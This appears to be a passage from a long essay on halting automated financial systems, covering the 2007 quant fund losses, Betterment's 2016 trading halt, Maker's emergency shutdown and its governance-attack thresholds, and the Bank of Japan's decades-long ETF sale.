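Stopping all trading when the employee found the error would have left clients with the portfolios that the faulty optimizer had produced. Selling everything would have removed the excess industry risk, but also every sound investment, while share prices were recovering from the crisis. The clients needed a corrected optimizer and enough trading to move to the new portfolios.

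### Three days in August 2007

In the summer of 2007, losses on American mortgages were spreading through the credit markets. The stock market had been fairly calm, but from 7 to 9 August several of the most successful computer-driven share funds suffered record losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that the funds had lost between 5% and 30% since the start of the month.

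Most of the worst-hit funds were "market neutral", meaning they tried to make money whether the market rose or fell. Such a fund might buy $100m of shares that its model rates highly and sell short $100m of shares that it rates poorly. If every share falls by 5%, the fund loses $5m on the first group and makes $5m on the second. It profits only if the first group does better than the second.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Every day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

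weight of a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) ÷ number of shares

For example, if three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday, the average is zero. The strategy sells the first short, ignores the second and buys the same amount of the third. It makes money if yesterday's moves partly reverse and loses if they continue. A big fund that takes several days to sell its holdings makes price moves continue, so the strategy is useful for detecting that kind of selling.

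The simulation covered thousands of American shares and ignored trading costs. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money chased the same opportunities. Real funds responded to falling returns by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed roughly $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money to earn in 2006 what $2 of positions had earned in 1998. They also ran the simulation at 8:1, which makes each day's gain or loss four times as large as at 2:1.

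| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | Value of $100m at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.4m |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.6m |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.9m |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.6m |

The last column compounds the daily returns. Khandani and Lo put the loss for the whole week at only 1.72%, because they added the daily returns and included a gain on Monday. On either calculation, most of the loss had been recovered by Friday evening.

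### How one sale becomes many

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large market-neutral funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. Closing meant selling the shares they owned and buying back those they had sold short. This lowered the prices of the shares they sold and raised the prices of those they bought back, so any other fund with similar positions lost money on both.

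Borrowing then spread the selling. A fund with $100m of its own money and a leverage limit of 8:1 can hold $800m of positions. If it loses $25m, the remaining $75m supports only $600m, so it has to close $200m of positions, or $8 for every $1 lost. Closing them moves prices further against the funds that remain.

The funds ended up with similar holdings, even if none had copied another, because many managers had studied the same price history, found the same patterns and used the same commercial risk software. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with an absurd strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even numbers. If enough funds followed it and one suddenly closed its positions, the others would lose money, whether or not the strategy was any good.

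Unlike AXA Rosenberg, the quantitative funds of 2007 had alarms, and their losses exceeded every standard statistical threshold. In the unleveraged simulation, the three-day loss was 7.6 times the usual three-day variation. The alarms correctly signaled an emergency, but funds usually responded by cutting positions, which added to the selling.

### What selling cost, and when

The next table applies the simulated returns to funds that each began Tuesday with $100m and leverage of 8:1, to show how much depended on when they reduced their positions. It assumes that they could do so at the day's closing prices without moving the market.

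| Decision | Value on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Close everything on Tuesday evening | $95.4m |
| Close everything on Wednesday evening | $84.6m |
| Close everything on Thursday evening | $74.9m |
| Halve the positions on Wednesday evening | $89.2m |
| Keep the strategy running | $92.6m |

A fund that closed its positions on Thursday made a temporary loss permanent. But a fund that closed them on Tuesday did better than one that kept going, which helps to explain why everyone rushed to get out. Each manager could gain by selling before the others, but their combined selling made the losses worse.

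Keeping the simulated strategy running also differs from freezing a portfolio, because the strategy picks new shares every day. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a second paper that used records of individual trades, offers a closer comparison. It simulated five portfolios based on well-known measures, such as a company's earnings relative to its share price, and changed their holdings only at the end of each month. The holdings therefore stayed the same throughout the week of 6 August, and by Friday evening the portfolios had recovered nearly all of the losses of the previous four days.

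Real funds might not have been able to wait, because they could freeze their portfolios only if their lenders allowed it. One of the five portfolios, based on companies' accounting value relative to their share prices, would have lost 24% between 1 and 7 August at 8:1 leverage. Khandani and Lo thought this loss would probably have forced a manager to reduce borrowing, if the manager had not done so already. The smaller portfolio would then have missed part of the recovery.

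A rebound was not guaranteed either. Prices recovered because the selling had pushed them away from what investors thought the shares were worth, and the shares traded on exchanges where new buyers could see this. Khandani and Lo suspected that the losses would have been larger and the recovery slower if the funds had held assets that rarely trade. If prices had fallen because of bad news about the companies, waiting might have achieved nothing.

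### What Khandani and Lo could not observe

Prices and trading volumes are on record, and newspapers reported some funds' losses, but the forced sale is an inference. Khandani and Lo did not identify a fund that started it, and they could not tell whether such a fund was responding to a lender's demand or had chosen to take less risk. They called their hypotheses tentative and asked readers to be sceptical.

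Several pieces of evidence are consistent with a big fund selling to raise cash, though. The simulated strategy lost money on 7 and 8 August while the wider stock market rose, so a general panic is an unlikely cause. The losses were worst among several groups of medium-sized companies, which are large enough for a big fund to trade but still offer this kind of strategy a reasonable profit. The quick rebound would also be expected after such a sale.

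The 2011 paper strengthened the case by looking at which shares people traded. If funds were closing positions based on the five measures, shares that ranked very high or very low on those measures should have changed hands unusually often. They did, and the measures explained more of the variation in trading in early August than they had in the first half of the year. The paper also dated two bursts of selling, one to the morning of 1 August and the other to 6 August, between the market's opening and 1 p.m. It found signs that firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell withdrew from the market starting on 8 August, much as they did in the flash crash of 2010.

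In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. In their second paper they doubted this, and thought even the managers directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. This seems likely, since each manager could see their own fund's losses but not the other funds' positions, and so could not easily tell a faulty model from a crowded trade.

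### Betterment's morning without trading

Betterment is a robo-adviser, a company whose software chooses and manages investments for its customers. In June 2016 it managed $4.8bn, all in exchange-traded funds. It served individual savers directly, as well as financial advisers who used it to run their clients' portfolios.

On 24 June, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, American shares had their largest sell-off in ten months. Betterment did not trade when the market opened at 9:30. Reuters' *Robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the halt lasted until noon. In American Banker's *Robo Adviser's Brexit Trading Freeze Backfires*, Betterment's spokesman, Joe Ziemer, said trading resumed at about 11:45. As a rule, Betterment never traded in the first half-hour of the day, so the halt added roughly an hour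 and three-quarters to its normal wait.

Ziemer said staff had followed the markets overnight and expected a chaotic opening. They then watched the spreads on the funds Betterment used, the number of firms quoting prices and the stability of those prices. When conditions looked normal again, Betterment resumed trading and processed the waiting transactions. In ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016), Ziemer added that the usual half-hour wait had spared customers from a brief market crash the previous August.

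A wide spread costs the customer money, though often not much. Suppose a customer wants to sell 200 shares in a fund worth $50 each. If the spread is 2 cents, the customer receives about $49.99 a share and loses $2. If the spread widens to 50 cents, the customer receives $49.75 a share and loses $50. The adviser can measure this cost and avoid it by delaying the sale, but the delay exposes the customer to a price change that nobody can predict. If the fund's price moves by 1% during the wait, the customer gains or loses $100.

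Other robo-advisers, including Wealthfront, SigFig and FutureAdvisor, kept trading. In InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016), SigFig's chief executive, Mike Sha, argued that a firm should halt only when trades are not executing properly, and he thought they were executing properly that day. Michael Kitces, a financial planner whose network used Betterment, pointed out that most of the fall came in the first half-hour and asked why the halt had lasted until nearly noon.

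### The complaint about notice

Betterment e-mailed the advisers who used its platform but did not notify its individual customers. ThinkAdvisor reported that day that Betterment had e-mailed "clients", but this probably meant the advisers, since InvestmentNews and American Banker both reported that individual customers received nothing. Ziemer defended this to American Banker by saying that those customers relied on Betterment to make daily investment decisions for them. Jon Stein, the chief executive, partly conceded the point. *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading* (Shidler, 2016) quotes him telling CNBC that the one change he would make was to put a notice in the app.

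Betterment's defence is reasonable for customers who had handed over all their decisions, because a human manager can also decide to wait until the afternoon to trade. It is weaker for customers who had asked to sell, and weaker still for advisers, who were responsible for their clients' money and could not act on their instructions. Aaron Klein, who ran an adviser software company, accepted the halt for individual customers but objected to locking out professionals who had hired Betterment to carry out trades.

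Some advisers did not mind the suspension, telling reporters that their clients were investing for the long term and lost nothing by waiting two hours. The advisers' more lasting concern was that they did not know what would trigger a suspension. Betterment's customer agreement warned that access might be limited when markets were volatile, but the company did not tell American Banker how much volatility would lead it to suspend trading. The thresholds for market-wide halts in the United States are public, so investors can at least plan for those.

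In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers. *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers' Disclosure, Suitability, and Compliance Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists among the matters to disclose the circumstances in which an adviser might override its algorithm, for example by halting trading in a stressed market. The example closely resembles Betterment's halt, but the guidance was general and may not have been a response to it. The guidance left advisers free to halt trading as long as they explained when they might do so.

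### Freezing, selling and correcting

"Stop the system" can mean "stop trading" or "sell everything", and the two have almost opposite effects. When Betterment stopped trading, its customers kept all their shares and remained exposed to the market. A fund that closed its positions in August 2007 ended that exposure but had to accept whatever prices it could get for a quick exit. Anyone who orders a stop should therefore have to specify which they mean.

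A freeze is usually a better first step than selling if the owner has no debts to meet and nobody has a strong reason to expect further losses. If selling a $100m portfolio in a day would push its price down by 2% on average, the sale would cost about $2m, while keeping the portfolio for another day is as likely to bring a gain as a loss. A freeze can also be reversed the next morning, whereas buying the portfolio back would incur market impact a second time.

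Heavy borrowing can reverse this judgement, because a lender may force a sale at a worse moment. A wind-down is a compromise, and is sometimes the only way to sell a very large holding.

The faster an error loses money, the less time people have to investigate before they act. At AXA Rosenberg's average rate of loss, spending a week to confirm the diagnosis would have cost clients about $1.7m, an amount Knight lost in ten seconds. Staff should cut the system off before looking for the cause of a fast error, but they can usually find the cause of a slow one first, provided that somebody sets a deadline that the person whose work is in question does not control. Rosenberg's three-month delay cost clients about $22m at the same average rate, although the true figure may be quite different because the losses were probably uneven.

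Correcting a slow error also takes time. If a manager moved 608 portfolios out of the same industries on the same day, its sales could push prices against its clients, as the funds' sales did in 2007. Spreading the trades over several weeks would reduce this cost, but someone has to manage the portfolios in the meantime. AXA Rosenberg's managers relied solely on the model for investment decisions, so if they had switched it off in June 2009, they would have had no established way to choose shares until the corrected version was ready.

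## Maker's emergency shutdown, a stop with rules for paying everyone out

The designers of Maker, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, chose its safe state from the start. Its emergency shutdown closes the system permanently, settles every loan and divides the assets among the people with a claim on them. When Betterment paused and the quantitative funds sold, by contrast, staff had to work out as they went along what should happen to the holdings.

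Ethereum is a shared record kept by many computers. It can run programs, called smart contracts, that hold assets and pay them out by fixed rules. Maker's contracts issue Dai, a token meant to be worth $1. To get Dai, a borrower deposits collateral, such as Ethereum's own currency, ether, in an account called a vault. The collateral must be worth more than the loan. If its value falls too far, the software auctions it to repay the debt, and outside traders called keepers bid for it.

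Holders of a second token, MKR, form an organisation called MakerDAO and vote on Maker's rules. If the auctions raise too little, the system creates new MKR and sells it to cover the shortfall. This dilutes the existing holders, so in normal times they bear the losses.

### From trigger to payout

MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* describes two ways to start a shutdown. MKR holders could approve one in a vote, or some of them could deposit a total of 50,000 MKR in a contract called the Emergency Shutdown Module, which destroyed the tokens. A minority could therefore stop the system against the majority's wishes, but only at a high price.

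The documentation divides what follows into nine steps, which amount to this:

1. The software blocks new loans, new liquidations and most changes to the rules.
2. It reads the latest recorded price of each type of collateral and uses that price for every claim.
3. For each loan, it sets aside enough collateral to cover the debt and cancels the debt. The borrower can withdraw the rest immediately.
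4. A waiting period lets the remaining auctions finish, or lets somebody cancel them.
5. The software fixes the total number of Dai and works out how much of each type of collateral one Dai can claim.
6. Dai holders lock up their tokens, which they cannot then transfer or unlock, and collect their share of each type.

Suppose a borrower has deposited one ether, worth $150, and borrowed 100 Dai against it. At shutdown, the software sets aside two-thirds of the ether, worth $100, for the Dai holders, and the borrower takes back the other third, worth $50. Dai holders can exchange each Dai for $1 of ether.

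If the ether is worth only $90 at shutdown, the borrower gets nothing back. Holders of the 100 Dai split all the ether, receiving 90 cents' worth for each Dai.

With several loans, and ignoring any surplus or debt of the system itself, the rule is:

payout per Dai = total of the smaller of each loan's debt and its collateral ÷ total debt

Who gets paid first matters when some loans are sound and others are not. Suppose the system has both of the loans above, each for 100 Dai, one with $150 of collateral and one with $90. Maker could have paid either the borrowers or the Dai holders first.

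| | Borrowers first (Maker's rule) | Dai holders first |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower with $150 of collateral | $50 | $40 |
| Borrower with $90 of collateral | $0 | $0 |
| Holders of the 200 Dai | $190, or 95 cents per Dai | $200, or $1 per Dai |

MakerDAO put borrowers first mainly because they would otherwise have less incentive to keep extra collateral in the system when a shutdown seemed likely. If they withdrew it, everyone else would be less safe. But this means that Dai holders, who may have chosen the token for its stability, bear a loss that MKR holders would normally bear. The system cannot pass the loss to MKR holders by selling new MKR during a shutdown, because nobody knows what MKR would be worth afterwards.

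Holders receive the same share for each Dai, whether they claim first or last. This removes one cause of rushes like the one in August 2007, when those who sold early did better. But people can still sell their Dai before a shutdown they expect.

The rules also fix the payout in ether, not dollars. If ether falls by 10% before a holder collects and sells it, a $1 claim yields 90 cents. Robert Leshner, founder of the lending system Compound, told CoinDesk (2020) that after a shutdown Dai "stops behaving like a stablecoin and begins behaving like ether".

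### Where the procedure could fail

The settlement depends on the prices recorded in step 2. If the software recorded $75 for an ether worth $150, it would treat the first borrower's collateral as too small to cover the debt and give all the collateral to the Dai holders. They would receive $1.50 for each Dai, and the borrower would lose $50.

An attacker who controlled the price feed could profit from this, and a shutdown would be too slow to prevent it. MakerDAO's technical documentation, *End*, estimates that a false price takes about half an hour to take effect, while the shutdown takes more than an hour.

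If the waiting period is too short, the software may calculate the total debt before the auctions have finished, and if it is far too long, nobody with Dai can be paid. Someone also has to start many of the steps, since a smart contract runs only when a person or another program calls it. MakerDAO expected most Dai holders to be unsure how to claim, and large amounts of Dai to be left over.

Maker had to update the procedure as the system grew. ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO DSSCure Audit* describes an added contract that collects figures from other parts of the system during a shutdown. The contract has a time limit, so payments are not delayed forever if one part fails to provide its figures.

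### The crash of March 2020

On 12 March 2020 ether fell by about 30% in a morning. So many people were trying to use Ethereum that fees soared and many keepers could not get their bids through. One keeper paid the high fees and won auctions with bids of almost nothing. Borrowers who had expected to lose a 13% penalty lost all their collateral. The largest of them lost around 35,000 ether, worth about $4m, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*

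MakerDAO's *Episode 77* (2020) contains the notes from a public call held while this was happening. Everyone could see the problem, but changes to the auction rules took 24 hours to take effect. One participant asked whether to consider an emergency shutdown, and another called it "a catastrophic move". When a third asked how bad things had to get before a shutdown, Cyrus Younessi, who advised on risk, replied that there was no specific threshold. Younessi suggested comparing the harm of a shutdown with the harm of selling new MKR to cover the losses, and preferred the sale because it would leave Dai fully backed.

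A shutdown would have helped borrowers by preventing new liquidations, though it would not have returned ether already sold. It would have hurt Dai holders, whose tokens were trading slightly above $1 and would have become claims on a falling currency. Borrowers and Dai holders could vote only if they also owned MKR. MKR holders would have avoided paying for the shortfall, but their tokens might have become worthless. They probably had more to lose from a shutdown than from carrying on.

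Triggering the shutdown was also expensive. A week later, buyers were paying about 265 Dai for each new MKR. At that price, destroying the required 50,000 MKR would have cost roughly $13m, while the shortfall was about $5m.

MakerDAO kept the system running, changed the auction rules and sold new MKR. I think this was the better choice for Dai holders because the sale found buyers, but it did nothing for borrowers who had already lost their collateral.

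Participants returned to the question on 20 March, in a call recorded in MakerDAO's *Episode 81* (2020). Younessi mentioned a possible rule that the shutdown be used only for technical faults, not for financial losses. Another participant asked which category the near-zero bids belonged to. The bids caused a financial loss, but they happened because the auctions did not work on a congested network. The call ended without an agreed rule.

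Participants also realised how many other systems depended on Dai. A shutdown would have broken Dai's connections to Compound, Aave and several others, whose users had no say in the decision. Rich Brown, who chaired the call, thought it naive to expect Maker to be running again a week after a shutdown.

### The shutdown that went ahead

MakerDAO did shut down an older system that spring, which few people still used. Maker had accepted only ether as collateral until November 2019, when it launched a version that took several types. It kept the old version running and renamed its token Sai. About $20m of Sai remained in March 2020, and thin trading made the old system harder to manage.

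According to MakerDAO's *A Guide to Single-Collateral Dai (Sai) Shutdown* (2020), MKR holders backed the closure in a poll that ran from 30 March to 6 April. A second vote was due on 24 April, followed by a grace period until 16:00 UTC on 12 May. Borrowers paid no fees during the grace period, which encouraged them to move their loans to the new system. Holders could exchange Sai for Dai on the open market.

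The old system's rules put the two groups in the opposite order. Sai holders could claim ether immediately, while borrowers had to wait six hours and might take a loss.

Formal Verification's newsletter *In The Week* reports that on 12 May a keeper had to close about 1,000 loans, 99% of those remaining, in batches of 100. Network fees were higher than expected, at more than $40 per batch, and MakerDAO's team had to keep topping up the keeper's account by hand. The fees totaled only a little over $400, but the process could have stalled if no one had been watching the account.

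Other projects also had to adjust to the shutdown. According to Compound, its users voted to make Sai less useful as collateral and to set aside all the interest on it as reserves, and the change took effect on 19 May.

Sai holders had to claim their ether themselves, and many seem not to have. CoinMarketCap's *Single Collateral DAI price* still lists a total supply of 6.66m Sai, about a third of the amount in March 2020, though the figure may be out of date. CoinGecko's *SAI / ETH* showed one Sai trading at 0.005267 ether in April 2024. That much ether was worth $1 when the price of ether was about $190, roughly its price at the shutdown.

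Ether has risen a great deal since then, so the people who forgot to claim have gained. They were lucky, because they had chosen a token meant to stay at $1 and its value came to depend on the price of ether. CoinDesk's *Single Collateral DAI* listed one Sai at $11.17 in May 2026, which would make 6.66m Sai worth about $74m.

### A stop that can be used as a weapon

A minority of MKR holders needed its own way to trigger a shutdown because someone could buy or borrow enough MKR to win a vote and pass a change that sent them all the collateral. Approved changes took effect only after a delay, which gave honest holders time to shut the system down and let everyone recover their assets.

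But anyone with enough MKR could use the same trigger to do harm. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a Maker research note from mid-2022, examines an attacker who first sells borrowed MKR, then triggers the shutdown and buys the MKR back after its price has collapsed. The note assumes that MKR falls from $1,500 to $75 and that the attacker can borrow 110,000 of them:

- profit from the fall = 110,000 × ($1,500 − $75) = $156.75m;
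- cost of the trigger = the threshold × $1,500.

The threshold was 150,000 MKR by then, so triggering the shutdown cost $225m and the attacker lost $68.25m. Earlier thresholds give different results under the same assumptions.

| Threshold | Cost of the trigger | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 MKR | $75m | $81.75m profit |
| 100,000 MKR | $150m | $6.75m profit |
| 150,000 MKR | $225m | $68.25m loss |

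MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) had raised the threshold from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR only that May. The calculation leaves out bets against Dai or ether, which could make an attack profitable even at the higher threshold, and a hostile government might not care about the cost. But the calculation assumes that the attacker could buy 150,000 MKR without pushing up the price, which is very generous to the attacker.

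Another flaw is that the threshold is set in MKR rather than dollars. However high it is, triggering a shutdown becomes cheaper as the price of MKR falls, which is likely to happen when Maker is already in trouble.

Raising the threshold also makes the trigger harder for honest holders to use. The research note points out that someone who learned of a serious fault would usually do better to sell their MKR than to destroy it. It suggests that MakerDAO consider disabling the trigger.

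*A new defence against governance attacks*, another research note, argued that honest holders probably could not act in time. They had 48 hours, but many large holders kept their MKR with custodians who could not move it that quickly, and it might not be clear whether an attack was real. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the majority could also disarm the module when it saw deposits arriving, and the depositors would lose their MKR without triggering a shutdown.

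The second note proposed a milder stop. Holders would lock up their MKR for perhaps a month instead of destroying it, and in return anyone could cancel pending changes for a week. A false alarm would then delay changes instead of shutting down the whole system. But a malicious minority could use that week to block an urgent repair.

### Sky removes the minority's trigger

Maker's successor, Sky, no longer has the minority trigger. In November 2024 its voters considered raising the threshold from 300,000 to 500,000 MKR, as set out in MakerDAO's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024). The 2022 research note had put 150,000 MKR at over 15% of the supply, so 500,000 would have been more than half, and a minority could not have used the trigger.

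Sky then disabled the module by setting the threshold to infinity. This was part of MakerDAO's *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025), a proposal to replace MKR with a new voting token, SKY. The change went live on 19 May 2025, according to Sky's *Upgrade Timeline*. The proposal gives no reason beyond the change of token. The old module accepted only MKR, so it would have needed replacing anyway, but the upgrade did not include a version for SKY. Earlier doubts about the trigger may have influenced that decision.

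The proposal did not remove the settlement procedure, so a majority vote can presumably still start a shutdown. Sky has also added narrower stops that skip the usual delay. They can halt liquidation auctions, block new borrowing or freeze a price feed, and a separate tool called Protego cancels approved changes before they take effect. These would have been useful in March 2020, when the choice was to wait 24 hours or close everything. But they depend on Sky's voters, so they offer little protection if an attacker controls the vote.

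Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, cited that danger in defending an emergency proposal that made it easier to borrow against MKR. When critics attacked the proposal, he said it was needed to prevent a takeover of the voting system, according to Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate*.

### Collateral that nobody has to manage

Maker could promise to pay everyone out because it held ether, which trades around the clock and which the software can divide into tiny fractions and send to thousands of people without finding a buyer first. Each Dai was also a claim for a fixed $1, so the software could calculate when it had paid enough.

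A factory cannot be divided this way, because a thousandth of its machinery is of little use to anyone. Maker faced a mild form of this problem when it began accepting claims on assets outside the blockchain. In a shutdown, Dai holders would have received tokens representing fractions of those assets, and somebody would still have had to collect the money.

Once Maker's contracts had paid out the ether, nothing more had to be done, because ether doesn't need anyone to run it. A public fund could hand out shares in its companies, but somebody would still have to oversee those companies.

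## The Bank of Japan's century-long sale of its shares

Maker could pay people out in ether without finding a buyer, but the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, owns a large part of the Japanese stock market and has to find buyers for its shares. At the end of September 2026 its exchange-traded funds (ETFs) were worth ¥113.1tn, or about $710bn, according to the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie's *日本央行ETF持仓浮盈半年飙涨33%* (2026). People, not software, made the decisions to buy and sell these funds, but the case shows how long a very large investor can take to exit after it stops buying. The bank ended its purchases with one decision and expects to remain a shareholder for about another 43 years.

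### Thirteen years of buying

The Bank of Japan started buying ETFs in December 2010 and greatly increased its purchases in 2013, according to The Edge Singapore. Most of the funds follow the TOPIX or the Nikkei 225, two indices of Japanese shares. The bank wanted to keep market turmoil from hurting business and household confidence, and hoped this would help the economy and raise inflation.

The Bank of Japan could buy quickly. On one Monday in March 2021 it bought ¥50.1bn of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), as Sano reported in *BOJ buys stock ETFs as usual after policy change*. It had just dropped a commitment to spend ¥6tn a year, but still allowed itself to spend up to ¥12tn a year.

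By August 2025 the bank held ETFs with a book value of ¥37.2tn, roughly what it had paid for them. Nakamura (中村, 2025), in *日本銀行が ETF・J-REIT の市場売却を決定*, a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research, estimated their market value at about ¥84tn. The holding was at one point about 7% of the market, according to *Market Reacts as Bank of Japan Announces ETF Unwind and Policy Tensions* (2025), though this is a rough figure from an investment firm's commentary.

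The Bank of Japan stopped buying shares in March 2024, when it judged that its 2% inflation target was within reach. That blocked new orders but left the existing position in place. The bank took another 18 months to announce what it would do with the shares it held.

### A pace borrowed from a much smaller sale

On 19 September 2025 the bank's policy board voted unanimously to sell about ¥330bn of ETFs a year, measured at book value. At that pace, selling the bank's ¥37.2tn of holdings would take about 113 years, and the governor, Kazuo Ueda, told reporters that the sale would take more than a century. The board's principles for the sale were to get appropriate prices and, as far as possible, to avoid losses and market disruption.

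*BOJ Holds Policy Rate at 1.25%, Doubles Down on Balance Sheet Unwinding* (Gehrke, 2026) traces the Bank of Japan's pace of ¥330bn a year to an earlier programme, in which the bank sold shares it had bought directly from commercial banks during two financial crises. The bank did not base the figure on how fast the market could absorb the shares. The earlier holding never exceeded about ¥2tn. The current one is 18 times as large, so selling it at a pace that suited the earlier one will take more than a century.

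The earlier programme also showed how an exit can go wrong. The bank began selling those shares in October 2007 but froze the sales a year later, when the collapse of Lehman Brothers shook the markets. Four months later it was buying shares from banks again. It resumed selling only in April 2016, under rules that capped daily sales of each share and suspended all selling if the market fell sharply. It finished in July 2025, eight months before its deadline. Nakamura puts the bank's total profit at about ¥3.5tn, including dividends, and notes that it had bought the shares when prices were very low.

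The bank began selling its ETFs in January 2026 and had reduced its holding by ¥5.3bn by the end of that month, according to Jiji Press' *BOJ Begins Unloading ETFs in Jan* (2026). At ¥330bn a year, it would need nearly two months to sell what it bought on that Monday in 2021.

The board raised the pace on 30 October 2026, again unanimously. From January 2027 the bank will sell about ¥860bn a year at book value, which it estimates at ¥2.46tn in market value. At that pace the sale would take an estimated 43 years, down from 112 at the old pace, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Japan Raises ETF Sales Pace* (2026). The bank calculated the 43 years by dividing its holding at the end of September by the new annual amount, and it has not set an end date.

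### Selling while the holding grows

The sales have not yet visibly reduced the value of the bank's holdings. The ETFs were worth about ¥94.2tn at the end of March 2026, according to *日銀ETFの巨額売却益で将来の日本財政をサポート* (Abe [阿部], 2026). Six months later they were worth ¥18.9tn more because share prices had risen, while the bank had sold perhaps ¥0.5tn at market value.

Whether the holding ever shrinks depends on how the bank measures its sales. If it sold a fixed ¥620bn a year at market value, its estimate for the first plan, it would be selling about 0.75% of ¥84tn, and the holding would grow in any year when prices rose by more than that. Shiomura (塩村, 2025), in *日銀の ETF 売却とスチュワードシップ責任*, notes that the TOPIX rose by about 4.5% a year over the previous two decades, a rate at which the bank would never finish selling.

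The bank fixed the amount at book value instead, which means selling roughly the same number of fund units each year, whatever their price. It will therefore run out of units eventually, but the market value of what remains can rise for a long time first. If the sale takes *N* years and prices grow at a rate *g*:

value after *t* years = starting value × (1 − *t*/*N*) × (1 + *g*)^*t*

The table uses Shiomura's 4.5% for *g*.

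| Annual sales at book value | Time to sell everything | Holding's market value peaks after |
|---|---|---|
| ¥330bn | 112 years | about 90 years |
| ¥860bn | 43 years | about 20 years |

Even at the new pace, the value of the bank's holding would grow until the late 2040s and peak at about ¥146tn, nearly 30% above its value in September 2026. The bank would have sold almost half its units by that peak. Inflation would account for part of the increase, and a long slump in share prices would change the result completely.

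### What the century measures

News reports often treat the 100 years as a sign of how hard it is to sell so many shares. The bank's own figures suggest otherwise. It estimated that the first plan's sales would make up about 0.05% of all trading, so for every ¥2,000 of shares that changed hands, the bank would sell ¥1. If it sold more each day, the time would shrink in proportion:

| Bank's share of market trading | Time to sell everything |
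|---|---|
| 0.05% (the 2025 plan) | 113 years |
| 0.5% | 11 years |
| 1% | 5.7 years |
| 5% | 1.1 years |

On the figures published in October 2026, selling at 5% of trading would take even less time, about ten months, because trading has grown.

The table leaves out how the sales would affect prices, so it does not prove that the bank could sell its shares in a year at a price it would accept. But there is a lot of room between 0.05% and 5%. The century-long schedule mostly reflects the bank's wish to avoid losses and disruption.

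One of these two reasons has weakened. Nakamura estimates that on 16 March 2020, the day of the third American trading halt, the ETFs were worth about ¥3tn less than the bank had paid for them. In September 2026 they were worth three times their book value, so prices would have had to fall by about two-thirds before the holding as a whole showed a loss.

The risk of disruption remains, and other investors would bear most of the losses. If the bank owns 7% of the market and its selling pushes every share down by 10%, they lose about ¥13 for each ¥1 the bank loses. A central bank that bought the shares to support public confidence cannot easily ignore those losses, as a private fund could.

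### How far a sale moves the price

Traders often estimate market impact with the square-root rule, which fits large orders in many markets reasonably well:

price change ≈ daily volatility × √(amount sold ÷ daily trading)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price move. The price move from a sale grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far.

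In late 2025, investors traded ¥5–6tn of shares a day on the Prime market, Tokyo's main section for large companies, according to NLI Research Institute's *日銀が ETF 売却を開始* (2025). Take ¥5.5tn, and assume a daily volatility of 1%. The first plan meant selling about ¥2.5bn a day:

1% × √(2.5 ÷ 5,500) ≈ 0.02%

Nobody could detect such a small effect among the market's ordinary movements. If the bank's sales made up 5% of trading, it would sell ¥275bn a day. The rule then gives a fall of about 0.22%, which also sounds manageable.

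But the bank would have to do this on about 300 days in a row to sell ¥84tn, and the rule doesn't predict the total fall in price reliably enough to be of much use in planning a sale. If we treat the whole sale as one order, the price falls by 1% × √(84 ÷ 5.5), or about 4%. If we treat each day's sale as a separate order and assume that its effect never fades, 300 falls of 0.22% compound to a drop of nearly half. The first estimate is almost certainly too low, and the second is probably too high.

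Researchers fitted the rule to orders that investors completed in hours or days and that usually made up a modest part of the market's trading. Other traders often didn't know who was selling or how much was left to sell. But everyone would know about the Bank of Japan's sale, and some would sell first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

A second difficulty is where the buyers' money comes from. If a fund sells a large stake in one carmaker, investors can pay for it by selling shares in another. But when someone sells shares in every large company at once, buyers must bring in money from bonds, bank deposits or abroad. Trading volume is a poor guide to how much of this money is available, because much of the volume can come from traders reselling to one another, as in the flash crash of 2010.

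### An announcement moves the market more than the sales

The September 2025 plan surprised investors. On the day of the announcement, before the bank had sold anything, the Nikkei 225 fell by as much as 1.8%, according to Bloomberg's *Japan stocks fall on ETF plan* (2025). If the bank's entire holding fell by the same percentage, it lost ¥1.5tn in value, more than twice what the bank intended to sell in a year.

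The planned sales were too small to justify such a drop. Mitchell, in *Bank of Japan's ETF sell-off is a sideshow*, blamed foolish markets. A kinder explanation is that investors, who did briefly wonder whether faster sales would follow, were reacting to that possibility. Two board members had also voted that day to raise interest rates, and the prospect of higher rates can lower share prices on its own. The market calmed down once investors had looked at the pace of the planned sales.

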